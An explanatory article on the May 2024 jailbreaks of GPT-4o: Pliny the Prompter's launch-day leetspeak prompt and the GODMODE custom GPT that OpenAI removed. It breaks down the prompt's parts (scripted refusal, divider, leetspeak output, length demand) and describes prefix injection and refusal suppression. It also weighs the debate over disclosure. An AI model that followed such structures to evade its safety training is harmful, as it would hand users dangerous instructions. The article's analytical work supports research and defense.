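# The GODMODE jailbreak of GPT-4o, May 2024: leetspeak prompts and a jailbroken custom GPT

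## GPT-4o, refusals, leetspeak and custom GPTs

In May 2024, a pseudonymous user called Pliny the Prompter published two jailbreaks of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest language model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The first was a prompt, posted on launch day, that made the model answer in leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits and symbols. The second was GODMODE GPT, a ready-made chatbot with a jailbreak built in, which OpenAI removed. The episode involved both disguised text and an attack shared as a chatbot, and researchers have also measured the effects of each separately.

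### GPT-4o and who could use it

OpenAI released GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes a single neural network that takes in any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. At launch, the public could only send it text and images and get text back, so attacks in May were limited to those formats. Most of the other capabilities came later. On English text and code, GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, the company's previous top model, at half the price for developers.

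GPT-4o was also unusually easy to access. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, more than a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week. The rollout to paying subscribers and free users began on the same day. Plus subscribers could send up to five times as many messages as free users, who dropped back to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, when they reached their limit. Until then, free users had only had GPT-3.5, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop* noted, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) remarked that OpenAI had never before offered its best model directly to people who did not pay. Developers could use GPT-4o at once through the API, which lets other programs send text to a model and get text back.

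Safety testing was still going on in May. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety document published in August, dates the work of its more than 100 outside testers from early March to late June. Much of that work was on voice, the new feature. OpenAI also evaluated text and images, and reported no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to continue text, using a very large collection of web pages, code and other writing. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer trains the model to give the kinds of replies the developer wants. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

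The GPT-4o card refers back to the safety work on GPT-4, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge sample replies, the developer turns their judgements into a reward score, and training nudges the model towards replies that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a classifier, built from GPT-4, that supplied an extra reward signal on some training prompts to steer the model towards refusing when appropriate.

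Training gives the model a tendency to refuse, spread through its numerical weights, and not a list of banned topics to consult. The model can therefore refuse too little or too much. On OpenAI's own text tests, GPT-4o scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe replies and 0.81 for avoiding needless refusals, so pushing harder on refusals means refusing more ordinary questions. The model also learns this tendency from examples, which cover some kinds of writing better than others. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it had some evidence that GPT-4's safety measures carried over to foreign languages, but had not tested this robustly.

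A filter is a separate program or model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. It can be as simple as a list of words or as complex as a second language model. *GuardReasoner* (2025), a paper on filters that reason before they judge, includes eight commercial services and 13 openly available models that can do this in its comparison, among them OpenAI's Moderation tool. In GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI ran its moderation model on transcripts of the user's speech and GPT-4o's reply, and blocked the reply if either contained potentially harmful language. For typed text, GPT-4o's system card refers readers to the section on content classifiers in the GPT-4 documentation.

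A message to a chatbot with both kinds of protection takes this route:

1. The user sends a message.
2. An input filter reads the message and may stop it there.
3. The model receives the system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user, and after it the message. It then writes a reply. Safety training has its effect here, and the reply may be a refusal.
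4. An output filter reads the reply and may block it.
5. The user sees whatever is left.

A refusal is therefore text that the model writes, while a block occurs when other software discards text. A jailbreak can succeed at step 3 and still fail at step 4. Not every service runs every filter, and a program that calls a model through the API may have different checks from ChatGPT's.

### Leetspeak and tokens

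Leetspeak, or leet, developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, the dial-up forerunners of internet forums. The name comes from "elite", a status that gave a user access to extra folders, games and chat rooms. By one account, users developed it to get past the text filters that operators used to discourage talk of hacking and other forbidden topics. If so, its use against chatbots is similar to its original purpose. It later became a general internet joke. Leetspeak has no fixed rules for replacing letters. An "a" can become "4" or "@", and any symbol will do if the reader can work it out.

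Suppose a forum bans the word "bread" by searching each post for that exact string. The filter blocks a post asking how to bake "bread" but misses one asking how to bake "br34d". The operator can add "br34d" to the list of banned words, but the list soon grows. If "b" can also be written as "8", "e" as "3" and "a" as "4", the word has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 spellings. Allowing "13" for "b" and "@" for "a" as well brings the total to 18. Looser matching causes errors too, and even the exact filter wrongly blocks "breadth".

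A language model shown the same post will normally explain how to bake bread, even though it receives tokens rather than letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Markus N., 2026) describes tokenization as grouping the characters of a text into tokens before the model is applied. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole word if the word is common and a fragment if it is not. Many people blame tokenization for a well-known error, in which even the largest models answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs.

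Respelling a word changes its tokens. "Bread" might be a single token, while "br34d" might be split into "br", "34" and "d", none of which is related to the word's meaning. The split depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-4o came with a new tokenizer, which reduced a short English greeting from 27 tokens to 24 and the same greeting in Gujarati from 145 to 33.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared replacing random characters in a text with deleting whole words. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest alone, whereas changing a single character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word differently, often into several unrelated pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer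 affects a model, found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos, such as "doctro" for "doctor", than those that work in smaller pieces.

Leetspeak disrupts a word's tokens more than its meaning. When Tao and colleagues compared changes that disturbed the tokens equally, deleting a content word shifted a model's internal representation of the text more than respelling one. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions coped surprisingly well with ordinary text split into tokens in ways that never occurred in training. The spelling in those tests was intact, so they only partly show that models can read respelled words like "br34d". But leetspeak has been on the web for decades and very probably appears in pre-training data. The surrounding words also help a model recognize a disguised one, as when "bake" appears near "br34d".

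A model can read a respelled word that its safeguards don't recognise. A keyword list will miss a spelling it doesn't contain. Whether a filter that is itself a language model catches the word depends on what the filter learned, and whether the model itself refuses depends on how far its safety training extended beyond normal spelling. Leetspeak is one kind of obfuscated text, which is text altered so that a model can still read it but a filter or safety training may not recognise it.

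Leetspeak can disguise the user's request, the model's answer, or both. In input obfuscation, the user disguises the request. For example, someone types "h0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d?" and gets a recipe in normal English. The input filter and the model both receive the altered text, while an output filter receives a reply in normal spelling. In output obfuscation, the user asks the model to disguise its answer. The request might be "How do I bake bread? Reply in leetspeak", and the recipe begins "pr3h34t th3 0v3n". The input filter and the model receive the question in normal spelling, and only the output filter receives altered text. If a model that would have refused the plain question now answers it, the cause must be the demand for a strange format or something else in the prompt, since the question itself was readable.

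### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

When a jailbreak prompt is shared as text, each user has to copy and paste it. Custom GPTs offered another way to share one. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that other people can use, with instructions, files and tools chosen by its builder. Building one takes no programming. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 and, according to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*, is now retiring them.

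OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes the parts of a custom GPT. Someone building a baking assistant, for example, would give it a name and a short description, which people see before they open it, and a few sample questions, called conversation starters, such as "Why didn't my loaf rise?" The builder would then write instructions that apply to every conversation, perhaps telling the GPT to use metric units and to ask what flour the user has. The builder could also upload up to 20 files for the GPT to draw on, such as a collection of recipes, and switch on tools like web search, image generation or code execution. Features called actions connect the GPT to outside services the builder chooses.

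A custom GPT has the same weights and safety training as ordinary ChatGPT. It differs in the text the model receives before the user's first message, because the builder's instructions work as a system prompt. *GPTRACKER*, a large study of misused GPTs by Shen, Shen and colleagues, traces the order of events in a conversation. The system prompt loads first and sets the GPT's behaviour, and then the model interprets the user's message. If the model needs a tool, it calls the tool and turns the data it gets back into a readable reply. If the system prompt contains a jailbreak, the user doesn't need to write one or know how it works.

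The user need not see the system prompt either. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* distinguishes permission to chat with a GPT from permission to view its settings, and GPTs shared by public link or in the store come only with permission to chat. When Shen and colleagues collected data on hundreds of thousands of GPTs in 2024, the system prompt field was empty for any account other than the builder's. The public sees the name, the description, the conversation starters and some details about the builder. Builders, in turn, cannot read people's conversations with their GPTs.

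A builder with a personal account could keep a GPT private, share it with anyone who had the link, or publish it in the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of public custom GPTs. The store opened in January 2024, at first only to paying customers. By then users had made over three million custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, though many were never shared. To list a GPT in the store, a builder had to save it for "Everyone" and verify a name or website. OpenAI set up human and automated review to check GPTs against its policies, and let users report any that broke them.

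In the store's first months, only subscribers could use it. On 29 May 2024, OpenAI announced that all free users could now use GPTs. Free users still could not build GPTs, and according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade*, they could send about ten GPT-4o messages at a time before ChatGPT reverted to GPT-3.5. Pliny the Prompter published GODMODE GPT the same day as OpenAI's announcement.

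## The prompt posted on GPT-4o's launch day

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on Monday 13 May 2024. According to VentureBeat (2024), which interviewed Pliny the Prompter later that month, Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 pm, about four hours later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, a blog post from the same week, placed the jailbreak four minutes into OpenAI's demonstration, but he may have had another post in mind. VentureBeat's time is safer to use because it comes with the text of the prompt. Mowshowitz wrote that the jailbreak likely came so quickly because existing techniques still worked on GPT-4o with small modifications.

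### The parts of the prompt

The prompt was a short template that anyone could paste into ChatGPT, with a blank for the user's request. It asked for a detailed answer and set out three numbered steps for the reply. First, the model had to write a refusal that opened with an apology. Second, it had to print a divider, a line of letters and symbols spelling out a message of love to Pliny. Third, it had to give another answer without the usual restrictions, entirely in leetspeak and above a minimum length. For a model that had learned to refuse questions about bread, a reply in this format would be an apology, the divider and then a long recipe beginning "pr3h34t th3 0v3n".

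VentureBeat did not test the prompt's parts separately, so any explanation of what each one contributed is a hypothesis. However, researchers had measured the effects of similar parts on earlier models in 2023.

The fixed format may have helped because post-training rewards models for following instructions closely. After writing step 1 of a numbered format, a model naturally continues to step 2, and a reply that stops at the refusal leaves the format incomplete.

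The scripted refusal is the oddest part of the prompt, because many jailbreaks try to prevent a refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) lists one method that tells the model to open with an affirmative sentence and another that forbids apologies, whereas Pliny's prompt asks for an apology. A model writes its reply one token at a time, each based on the text so far, and a refusal normally comes at the start and ends the reply. Here the model could write the refusal it had learned and still have two steps of the prompt left to follow.

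The divider may have helped by separating the refusal from what followed, so that the second answer read like the start of a new text. Its strange characters may also have had an effect. The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a later podcast interview with Pliny, describe dividers as a source of "steered chaos" that pulls a model away from the kinds of text it was trained on. If that is right, safety training has less effect because the conversation no longer resembles its examples. The divider was also a signature, and the same notes claim that models have since absorbed it so thoroughly that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages.

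The prompt asked for leetspeak only in the answer, so this was output obfuscation. The leetspeak could have hidden the answer from a filter that looked for particular words, if ChatGPT ran one on text replies at the time. It could also have affected the model itself, because a model generates each token based partly on what it has already written in its reply. If safety training relied mainly on examples in normal spelling, a forbidden answer in leetspeak might be less likely to trigger a refusal partway through.

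A short refusal cannot meet a minimum length, so the requirement may have pushed the model towards a real answer. It probably also made the answers more detailed.

One small experiment suggests that a model can follow such a format and still refuse. In *Jailbreak Paradox* (June 2024), Rao, Choudhury and Aditya machine-translated three jailbreaks into Tamil and tried each on three models with a harmful request. One jailbreak was a leetspeak prompt by Pliny with what looks like the same divider. GPT-4o wrote the refusal, printed the divider, and then repeated the apology in leetspeak where the forbidden answer should have gone. The two weaker models failed to understand the prompt. Llama-2, for example, began explaining what leetspeak is.

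Another of the three jailbreaks, built around writing code, did work on GPT-4o in Tamil, so translation did not defeat every attack. But the test was a single trial of a translated prompt a month after launch, so it can't establish how the English original behaved on 13 May. It does show that leetspeak in a reply doesn't prove a jailbreak has worked.

### What the prompt unlocked

VentureBeat's two examples of what ChatGPT would do after a user entered the prompt are writing explicit song lyrics and attempting a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. OpenAI had reasons to restrict both, but neither gives a user much power to hurt other people. Claims about GODMODE GPT two weeks later were much more serious. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reported that the custom GPT gave instructions for making an incendiary weapon. VentureBeat credits Pliny with getting drug-making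 instructions out of language models, but does not link them to this prompt.

Mowshowitz wrote that Pliny claimed a "full" jailbreak, but two examples are weak evidence for that. VentureBeat doesn't report how many requests anyone tried, how many failed, or how often the prompt needed a second attempt. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests a model answers under a given attack.

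### Pliny the Prompter

Pliny gave the interview by direct message, on condition of staying pseudonymous. The name comes from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist and encyclopedist. At the time, Pliny did contract work that included some red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Pliny also ran a community of jailbreakers on the chat platform Discord, whose early members challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs. It is uncertain how long Pliny had been jailbreaking. Pliny said about nine months, but VentureBeat dates the Discord community to May 2023, a year before the interview.

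Pliny starts with a new model by testing whether it will role-play, how it writes poems and songs, and whether it can translate between languages or encode and decode text. Pliny also tries to work out what the system prompt might contain. Most of these tests are harmless, but each ability is a possible route for an attack. For example, a model that writes fluent leetspeak can obey an order to answer in it. In the later podcast, Pliny attributed the work almost entirely to intuition and to forming a bond with the model, which makes the method hard for anyone else to check. The Latent Space notes distinguish "hard" jailbreaks, which are single templates, from "soft" ones, which build up over several messages. The launch-day prompt was a hard jailbreak, so other people could use it without Pliny's intuition.

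Pliny's motives were partly personal. They told VentureBeat that they intensely disliked being told they couldn't do something, and that a new jailbreak felt like a victory over the many researchers working against them. They also spoke of "liberating" the AI, and wanted to persuade people that guardrails and content filters achieve little and that developers should remove them. They argued that removing them would allow useful things such as humour, songs and medical or financial analysis, and would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. The lyrics and the X-ray support the argument about useful things quite well, but they are weaker evidence that guardrails achieve little, because getting past a rule about song lyrics reveals little about protection against serious harm.

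Pliny counted GPT-4o among the easiest models to jailbreak, along with Google's gemini-pro and Anthropic's Haiku. Pliny found the hardest to be products that limited the input, for instance to voice only, and products with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Copilot. In these cases the main obstacle was the product around the model. The ranking reflects one person's experience and includes no figures. It also seems to conflict with Pliny's opinion that content filters are fruitless.

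### Whether OpenAI patched it

VentureBeat wrote that the prompt worked until OpenAI patched it, but did not date or describe the fix. In the interview, Pliny said that, to their knowledge, none of their jailbreaks had been fully patched. People sometimes reported that a prompt had stopped working, but Pliny could get it working again with a few retries or by changing a couple of words.

Both statements can be true, because "patched" has no settled meaning for a language model. A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty lines of code, but a model's weights contain no such lines. OpenAI could have added the prompt's text to a filter or trained the model on examples of the attack, and either might have blocked the original wording but not a close variant.

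Chance matters too, since a chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt. If a fix cut the prompt's success rate to 20% per attempt, someone who tried it once would probably conclude that it no longer worked. Five attempts would still have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming they were independent.

Pliny kept using the structure. In July 2024, Willison recorded a prompt that Pliny had written against GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that had been given a system prompt for translating English into French. Pliny asked for a haiku, then a decorated divider, then further output, all in English. Willison took it as a sign that OpenAI's new training to make models follow their system prompts was "not quite there yet". A haiku is harmless, though, so the example doesn't show that the structure could still get the model to produce content it had been trained to refuse.

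VentureBeat gave no block rate for the launch-day prompt, and its word "patched" may mean only that the exact text had stopped working reliably. Anthropic was more precise about a later fix. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of the model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic added that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks was "probably impossible".

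### The debate over publishing jailbreaks

Pliny posted the prompt publicly while it still worked, so anyone could copy it. When asked about people who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, Pliny replied that offence is the best defence, and that responsible red teaming offers the best chance to find and fix harmful flaws before they get out of hand. Pliny called public disclosure a service to the companies, which had sent Pliny warnings but had never imposed a ban.

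Rao and colleagues support part of this case. They argue that researchers should put more effort into finding new attacks, because no detector can catch every jailbreak of every model, but developers can block a known attack fairly easily. However, they want developers to fix those attacks before malicious users discover them, whereas a post on X gives the prompt to both groups at the same time.

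Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are mainly concerned with that head start in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They warn that bad actors can use an openly posted jailbreak to collect dangerous information until the developer blocks it. They prefer the older cybersecurity custom of giving a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. Yet they hold developers responsible for much of the open posting. Many companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports in some of the most dangerous categories, but participants must sign agreements that can keep their findings secret indefinitely, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, he received only an automated reply.

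Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can fix what jailbreakers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think they usually can. If so, delaying publication keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the harm. Pliny claims that no company has fully patched any of Pliny's jailbreaks, which suggests that developers can't fix them but also undermines Pliny's defence of publishing. If fixes never fully work, the hope of a fix can't justify releasing a working prompt. Pliny could still argue that people ought to know how weak the safeguards are. A demonstration with the prompt withheld could also show this, although outsiders would have to trust that it was real.

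The harm also depends on what a jailbreak unlocks. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale, written mainly with cyberattacks in mind, that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can obtain it. A copy-and-paste prompt on X would score high on the last two, but explicit lyrics and a chatbot's reading of an X-ray would score very low on the first. The launch-day post is therefore a weak example of the danger, but posting jailbreaks this way becomes riskier as models become more capable.

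A jailbreak can also be made public through a coordinating body instead of a post on X. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, describes a different GPT-4o jailbreak, which relied on questions about a particular period of history. The centre has coordinated reports of software flaws, and the fixes for them, since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would alert every affected company, allow time for a fix and then help the finder publish a general description, while keeping the full prompts confidential. The scheme might not have attracted Pliny, who did not take part in a $30,000 challenge from Anthropic amid a dispute over making the data public.

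## GODMODE GPT and its removal

On 29 May 2024, sixteen days after posting the launch-day prompt, Pliny the Prompter announced GODMODE GPT on X. In the post, which Tom's Hardware reproduced, Pliny described a custom GPT with a built-in jailbreak prompt that got past "most guardrails". Pliny called it an "out-of-the-box liberated ChatGPT" that would let everyone experience AI the way it was always meant to be. Pliny built it with OpenAI's GPT editor, so it ran on OpenAI's servers and opened inside ChatGPT like any other custom GPT.

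### The screenshots and Futurism's test

Pliny posted screenshots of conversations with the GPT. In one, a user asks how to make an illegal drug, breaking up the drug's name with underscores and a digit and running the other words together. The reply opens with "Sur3, h3r3 y0u ar3 my fr3n" and then gives full instructions. According to TweakTown's *Hacker releases jailbroken version of ChatGPT called 'Godmode GPT'*, another example gave instructions for making an incendiary weapon from household items.

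Pliny chose which conversations to show, so the screenshots may leave out failed attempts. Better evidence comes from Futurism, a technology news site whose reporters tried the GPT while it was still online. They asked for help making a different illegal drug and called the attempt "a resounding success". They also got information on how to hotwire a car. The jailbreak therefore worked for someone other than Pliny, on questions Pliny had not picked. BGR, another technology site, retold Futurism's results.

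OpenAI told Futurism that it knew about the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies", but did not name the policy or describe the action. BGR's writer then tried to open GODMODE GPT and found that it no longer worked, so the action evidently included taking it offline.

### When OpenAI removed it

Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI removed the GPT only a few hours after Pliny posted it. BGR and TweakTown reported only that it was gone by the time they wrote. None of the three gave a clock time for the launch or the removal, so the GPT's exact lifespan is unrecorded. BGR wrote that the launch was "earlier this week", so OpenAI had removed it by the end of that week at the latest.

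The order of events is also uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI took the GPT down after it went "moderately viral" and Futurism reported on it. But Best of AI's *Hacker Releases Jailbroken "Godmode" Version of ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of Futurism's article, dates the article to 31 May, which is too late to have prompted a removal within hours of the announcement on 29 May.

Several explanations would reconcile the two accounts. The date on the summary may be the day Best of AI picked up the article, which Futurism may have published earlier. Futurism could also have alerted OpenAI before publishing, when its reporters asked for comment. Or OpenAI may have noticed the posts on X on its own. The coverage doesn't establish which of these happened, so Futurism's role in the removal is unproven.

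OpenAI had acted quickly against a popular custom GPT before. The Daily Dot reported that a builder named Blumenthal had loaded newly unsealed court documents about Jeffrey Epstein into a custom GPT and shared it by link. It went viral, and Blumenthal soon received a message from OpenAI's moderation process. OpenAI shut the GPT down before Blumenthal could add the later batches of documents. Its reported instructions told the model to act as an expert on the case and be opinionated, and they contained no jailbreak. Wide attention may therefore have contributed to both removals, although two cases are too few to show a pattern.

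Removing GODMODE GPT did not necessarily fix the weakness it used. BGR's writer was certain that OpenAI had also acted against similar instructions in other GPTs, but this was a guess, as OpenAI's statement referred only to the one GPT. OpenAI was in a good position to do more because it stored Pliny's instructions and could presumably read them in full. But Pliny still had them too and could have tried a reworded version.

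### What the ready-made version changed for users

In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) wrote that he first thought custom GPTs were "ChatGPT in a trench coat", a wrapper around standard GPT-4 with some prewritten prompts. After using them more, he thought their features could add up to something more interesting. A jailbreak needs only the right text before the user's question, so its builder doesn't need uploaded files or connections to outside services.

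To use the launch-day prompt, a person had to find and copy it, then retry or reword it if the model refused. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny described such changes as easy, but had practised for months. A newcomer might not know which words to change, or that changing them could help.

With GODMODE GPT, a user only had to open a link and type, because the jailbreak was already in the hidden instructions. If the jailbreak stopped working, the builder could revise the instructions once for everybody, and users wouldn't have to find and copy a new version themselves.

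Visitors may still have had to learn to disguise their requests, as the user did in the screenshot of the drug question. BGR's retelling doesn't give the wording of Futurism's questions, so it is unclear whether questions in normal spelling also worked.

A jailbreak shared as a custom GPT is also easier for a company to shut down. GODMODE GPT's users had no copy of its instructions, so OpenAI could cut them all off by removing one GPT, whereas people who have copied a prompt keep it after the original post disappears. BGR's writer concluded that anyone who wanted a jailbreak to last should avoid sharing it as a custom GPT. But the company has to find the GPT first, and other GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules stayed online for much longer.

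Researchers could read the launch-day prompt and form hypotheses about its parts, whereas GODMODE GPT's instructions were hidden and they could see only its replies. This weakens the defence that Pliny's releases were a form of public research. But until OpenAI removed the GPT, journalists with no experience of jailbreaking could use it to test Pliny's claim in a few minutes.

### The opening of GPTs to free users

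On the day Pliny announced GODMODE GPT, OpenAI opened custom GPTs to free users, as it had promised when it presented GPT-4o. In the same post, OpenAI announced that free users also had web browsing, image input, data analysis and file uploads. Until then, only customers on the paid Plus, Teams and Enterprise plans could use custom GPTs, according to Techzine's *Free ChatGPT version now also offers access to custom GPTs*.

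Building a GPT still required a subscription, which Tom's Guide priced at $20 a month, but people without one could use Pliny's GODMODE GPT for free. A day earlier, they would have had to pay to use it.

Free users could already paste a jailbreak prompt into an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o, so the change mainly saved them effort. It could also save messages, since they were limited to about ten with GPT-4o at a time. Someone who needed four attempts to get a copied prompt working would have only six messages left for questions, while a jailbreak that worked from the first message would leave all ten.

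None of the reports says that Pliny chose the date because free users could now open GPTs. The announcement did promise access for "everyone", but that is weak evidence of planning, since Pliny had wanted to remove restrictions for all users long before then.

No one has published a count of how many people used GODMODE GPT. Tom's Hardware's phrase "moderately viral" describes attention on X, and many people who see a post never open its link. OpenAI would have had the figures but gave none in its statement to Futurism.

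It is also unclear whether Pliny listed GODMODE GPT in the GPT Store. BGR's writer said Pliny must have known it would not last long there, but the writer may have meant custom GPTs in general. Tom's Hardware placed it only on "the ChatGPT website". Pliny could have shared it by link alone, as Blumenthal did. If it was listed, a GPT with "GODMODE" in its name got past the store's review, at least for a few hours. If Pliny shared it only by link, the episode is not evidence of how well the store screened its listings.

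### How many restrictions it removed

Several reports described the jailbreak as more complete than Pliny had claimed. Tom's Hardware wrote that Pliny had got GPT-4o to bypass "all of its restrictions", though the same article quoted Pliny's weaker phrase, "most guardrails". TweakTown attributed the stronger claim to Pliny, reporting that "according to the hacker" the GPT had no guardrails at all, but later in the article it wrote that the screenshots seemed to show the model bypassing some of them.

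Pliny's wording is more plausible, but the published tests can't confirm even that. They cover only a few requests, about two drugs, an incendiary weapon and hotwiring a car. Tom's Hardware also mentioned swearing, a much smaller departure from ChatGPT's normal behaviour. The coverage reports no failures, but nobody published an attack success rate for the custom GPT or the launch-day prompt.

Futurism's two successes are too few to show how reliably GODMODE GPT worked. Even if it had answered only half of all forbidden requests, two requests picked at random would both have succeeded a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The successes do show that the GPT worked for someone other than Pliny.

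These tests counted the jailbreak as successful if the model answered instead of refusing. None of the reports describes anyone checking whether the instructions were correct, and the reporters had good reasons not to follow them. A language model can write a confident-sounding recipe with a wrong quantity or a missing step, and a reader without expertise may not notice. The tests are therefore little evidence of how useful the answers were.

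### Whether leetspeak was responsible

The launch-day prompt asked for leetspeak only in the answer. In the GODMODE GPT screenshot, the user also disguised the question, and the model replied in leetspeak. Either the input obfuscation or the output obfuscation could have helped to get past the model's safety training or a filter.

Tom's Hardware acknowledged that Pliny might just enjoy leetspeak and have broken the restrictions in some other way. Futurism asked OpenAI whether the leetspeak was used to get around the guardrails, and OpenAI did not answer that question. Best of AI's summary treats leetspeak as the apparent method but notes that it is unclear how it worked.

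The reply's spelling doesn't settle the matter. The hidden instructions may have required leetspeak, as the launch-day prompt did, or the model may have been imitating the user, since chatbots often match the style of the message they receive. In the second case, the spelling might have played no part in the jailbreak.

A fairly simple experiment could have distinguished between these explanations. Someone with access to the instructions could have run the same forbidden requests through four versions of the test, varying whether the question was disguised and whether the answer had to be in leetspeak. If normal spelling in both had worked just as often, the leetspeak would have been unnecessary. Outsiders could have compared normal and disguised spellings of the same question, but they had only a few hours and could not change the instructions. No such comparison appears in the coverage.

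### Whether the answers added any harm

A common objection to worrying about such jailbreaks is that the information is online anyway. BGR's writer granted that people could probably find this kind of material without a chatbot, but said it would take longer. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that a good search would turn up basically everything GODMODE GPT offered, and that this was no surprise because ChatGPT had learned from the internet.

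A model can add something to public text even though, as the reader rightly said, much of its knowledge comes from that text. Someone whose bread has failed to rise can find hundreds of recipes with a search engine, but must work out which advice applies. A chatbot can ask about the flour and the oven, combine facts from many sources and suggest what went wrong. Each fact may be public even though no single page contains the diagnosis. Saving time matters most for people who would have given up on a longer search.

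The possibility of errors weakens this reply. Someone searching the web can compare several pages and consider who wrote them, while GODMODE GPT gave one answer from a model operating outside its intended limits. Leetspeak could make mistakes more likely, because digits stand for letters as well as quantities. In "4dd 3 3ggs", only the middle digit is a quantity. That is easy to work out in a short sentence about eggs, but harder in a long list of measurements.

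To measure the added harm, researchers would have to compare people using the jailbroken chatbot with people using only a search engine, and have experts score what each group produced. None of the reports describes such a test of GODMODE GPT. The objection is fairly persuasive for the requests that Pliny and Futurism showed. Instructions for hotwiring a car have long been easy to find, and a GPT that existed for a few hours probably added little to what a determined person could already learn.

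The objection is weaker as a defence of the jailbreak itself, because the same instructions might have unlocked answers that are harder to find. Security researchers tend to judge a flaw by what it makes possible. In its notice about a later GPT-4o jailbreak, the coordination centre CERT/CC defined the impact as a bypass of the model's safety rules. OpenAI similarly gave a policy violation as its reason for removing GODMODE GPT and made no claim about how dangerous the answers were.

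How much a jailbreak matters therefore depends partly on the model. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* records an investigation in which NBC News jailbroke four later OpenAI models and reportedly obtained instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A search engine is less of a substitute for a model in those fields, because a beginner would struggle to find the relevant material or tell good advice from bad. As with GODMODE GPT, obtaining instructions doesn't prove that they would work.

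Two of the four models in that investigation, oss-20b and oss-120b, have weights that anyone can download. BGR's writer had pointed out in 2024 that people could avoid a company's oversight by running an open model on their own computers. OpenAI could end access to GODMODE GPT within hours because every conversation passed through its servers, but it can't cut off access to a model that people have downloaded.

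## What leetspeak did alone and in combination: a 2023 experiment

Nobody outside OpenAI could test GODMODE GPT's parts one at a time while it was online, but Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, had tested similar parts on earlier models the year before. In *Jailbroken* (2023), they tried 30 methods, including leetspeak, on GPT-4 and two other chatbots. They gave a talk on the paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and researchers still use its two explanations of why jailbreaks work.

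### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Chatbots are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and these goals are usually compatible. The failure called "competing objectives" occurs when a prompt makes them conflict.

In a method Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, the user tells the model how to begin its reply. For example, a model may have learned to refuse questions about bread. A user asks it for a recipe and adds that the reply must begin "Gladly, here is my recipe." The model writes that sentence because the instruction to do so is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In the model's pre-training text, a refusal rarely follows such a sentence, so the model is most likely to continue with a list of ingredients.

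In a related method, refusal suppression, the user tells the model not to apologize, add disclaimers, or use any of the words that refusals usually contain. Any ordinary refusal would break these rules, even though they don't mention the subject of the request. This makes the model more likely to start answering, and once it starts, it tends to continue.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. This can happen because pre-training uses much more text, and more varied text, than safety training. For example, if a model learned Morse code from the web but learned to refuse bread questions only from examples in plain English, it may answer a bread question in Morse code. It can read the question but hasn't learned to refuse one in that form. Wei and colleagues put leetspeak in this group, along with replacing a sensitive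 word with a synonym or splitting it into pieces. The group also includes requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data.

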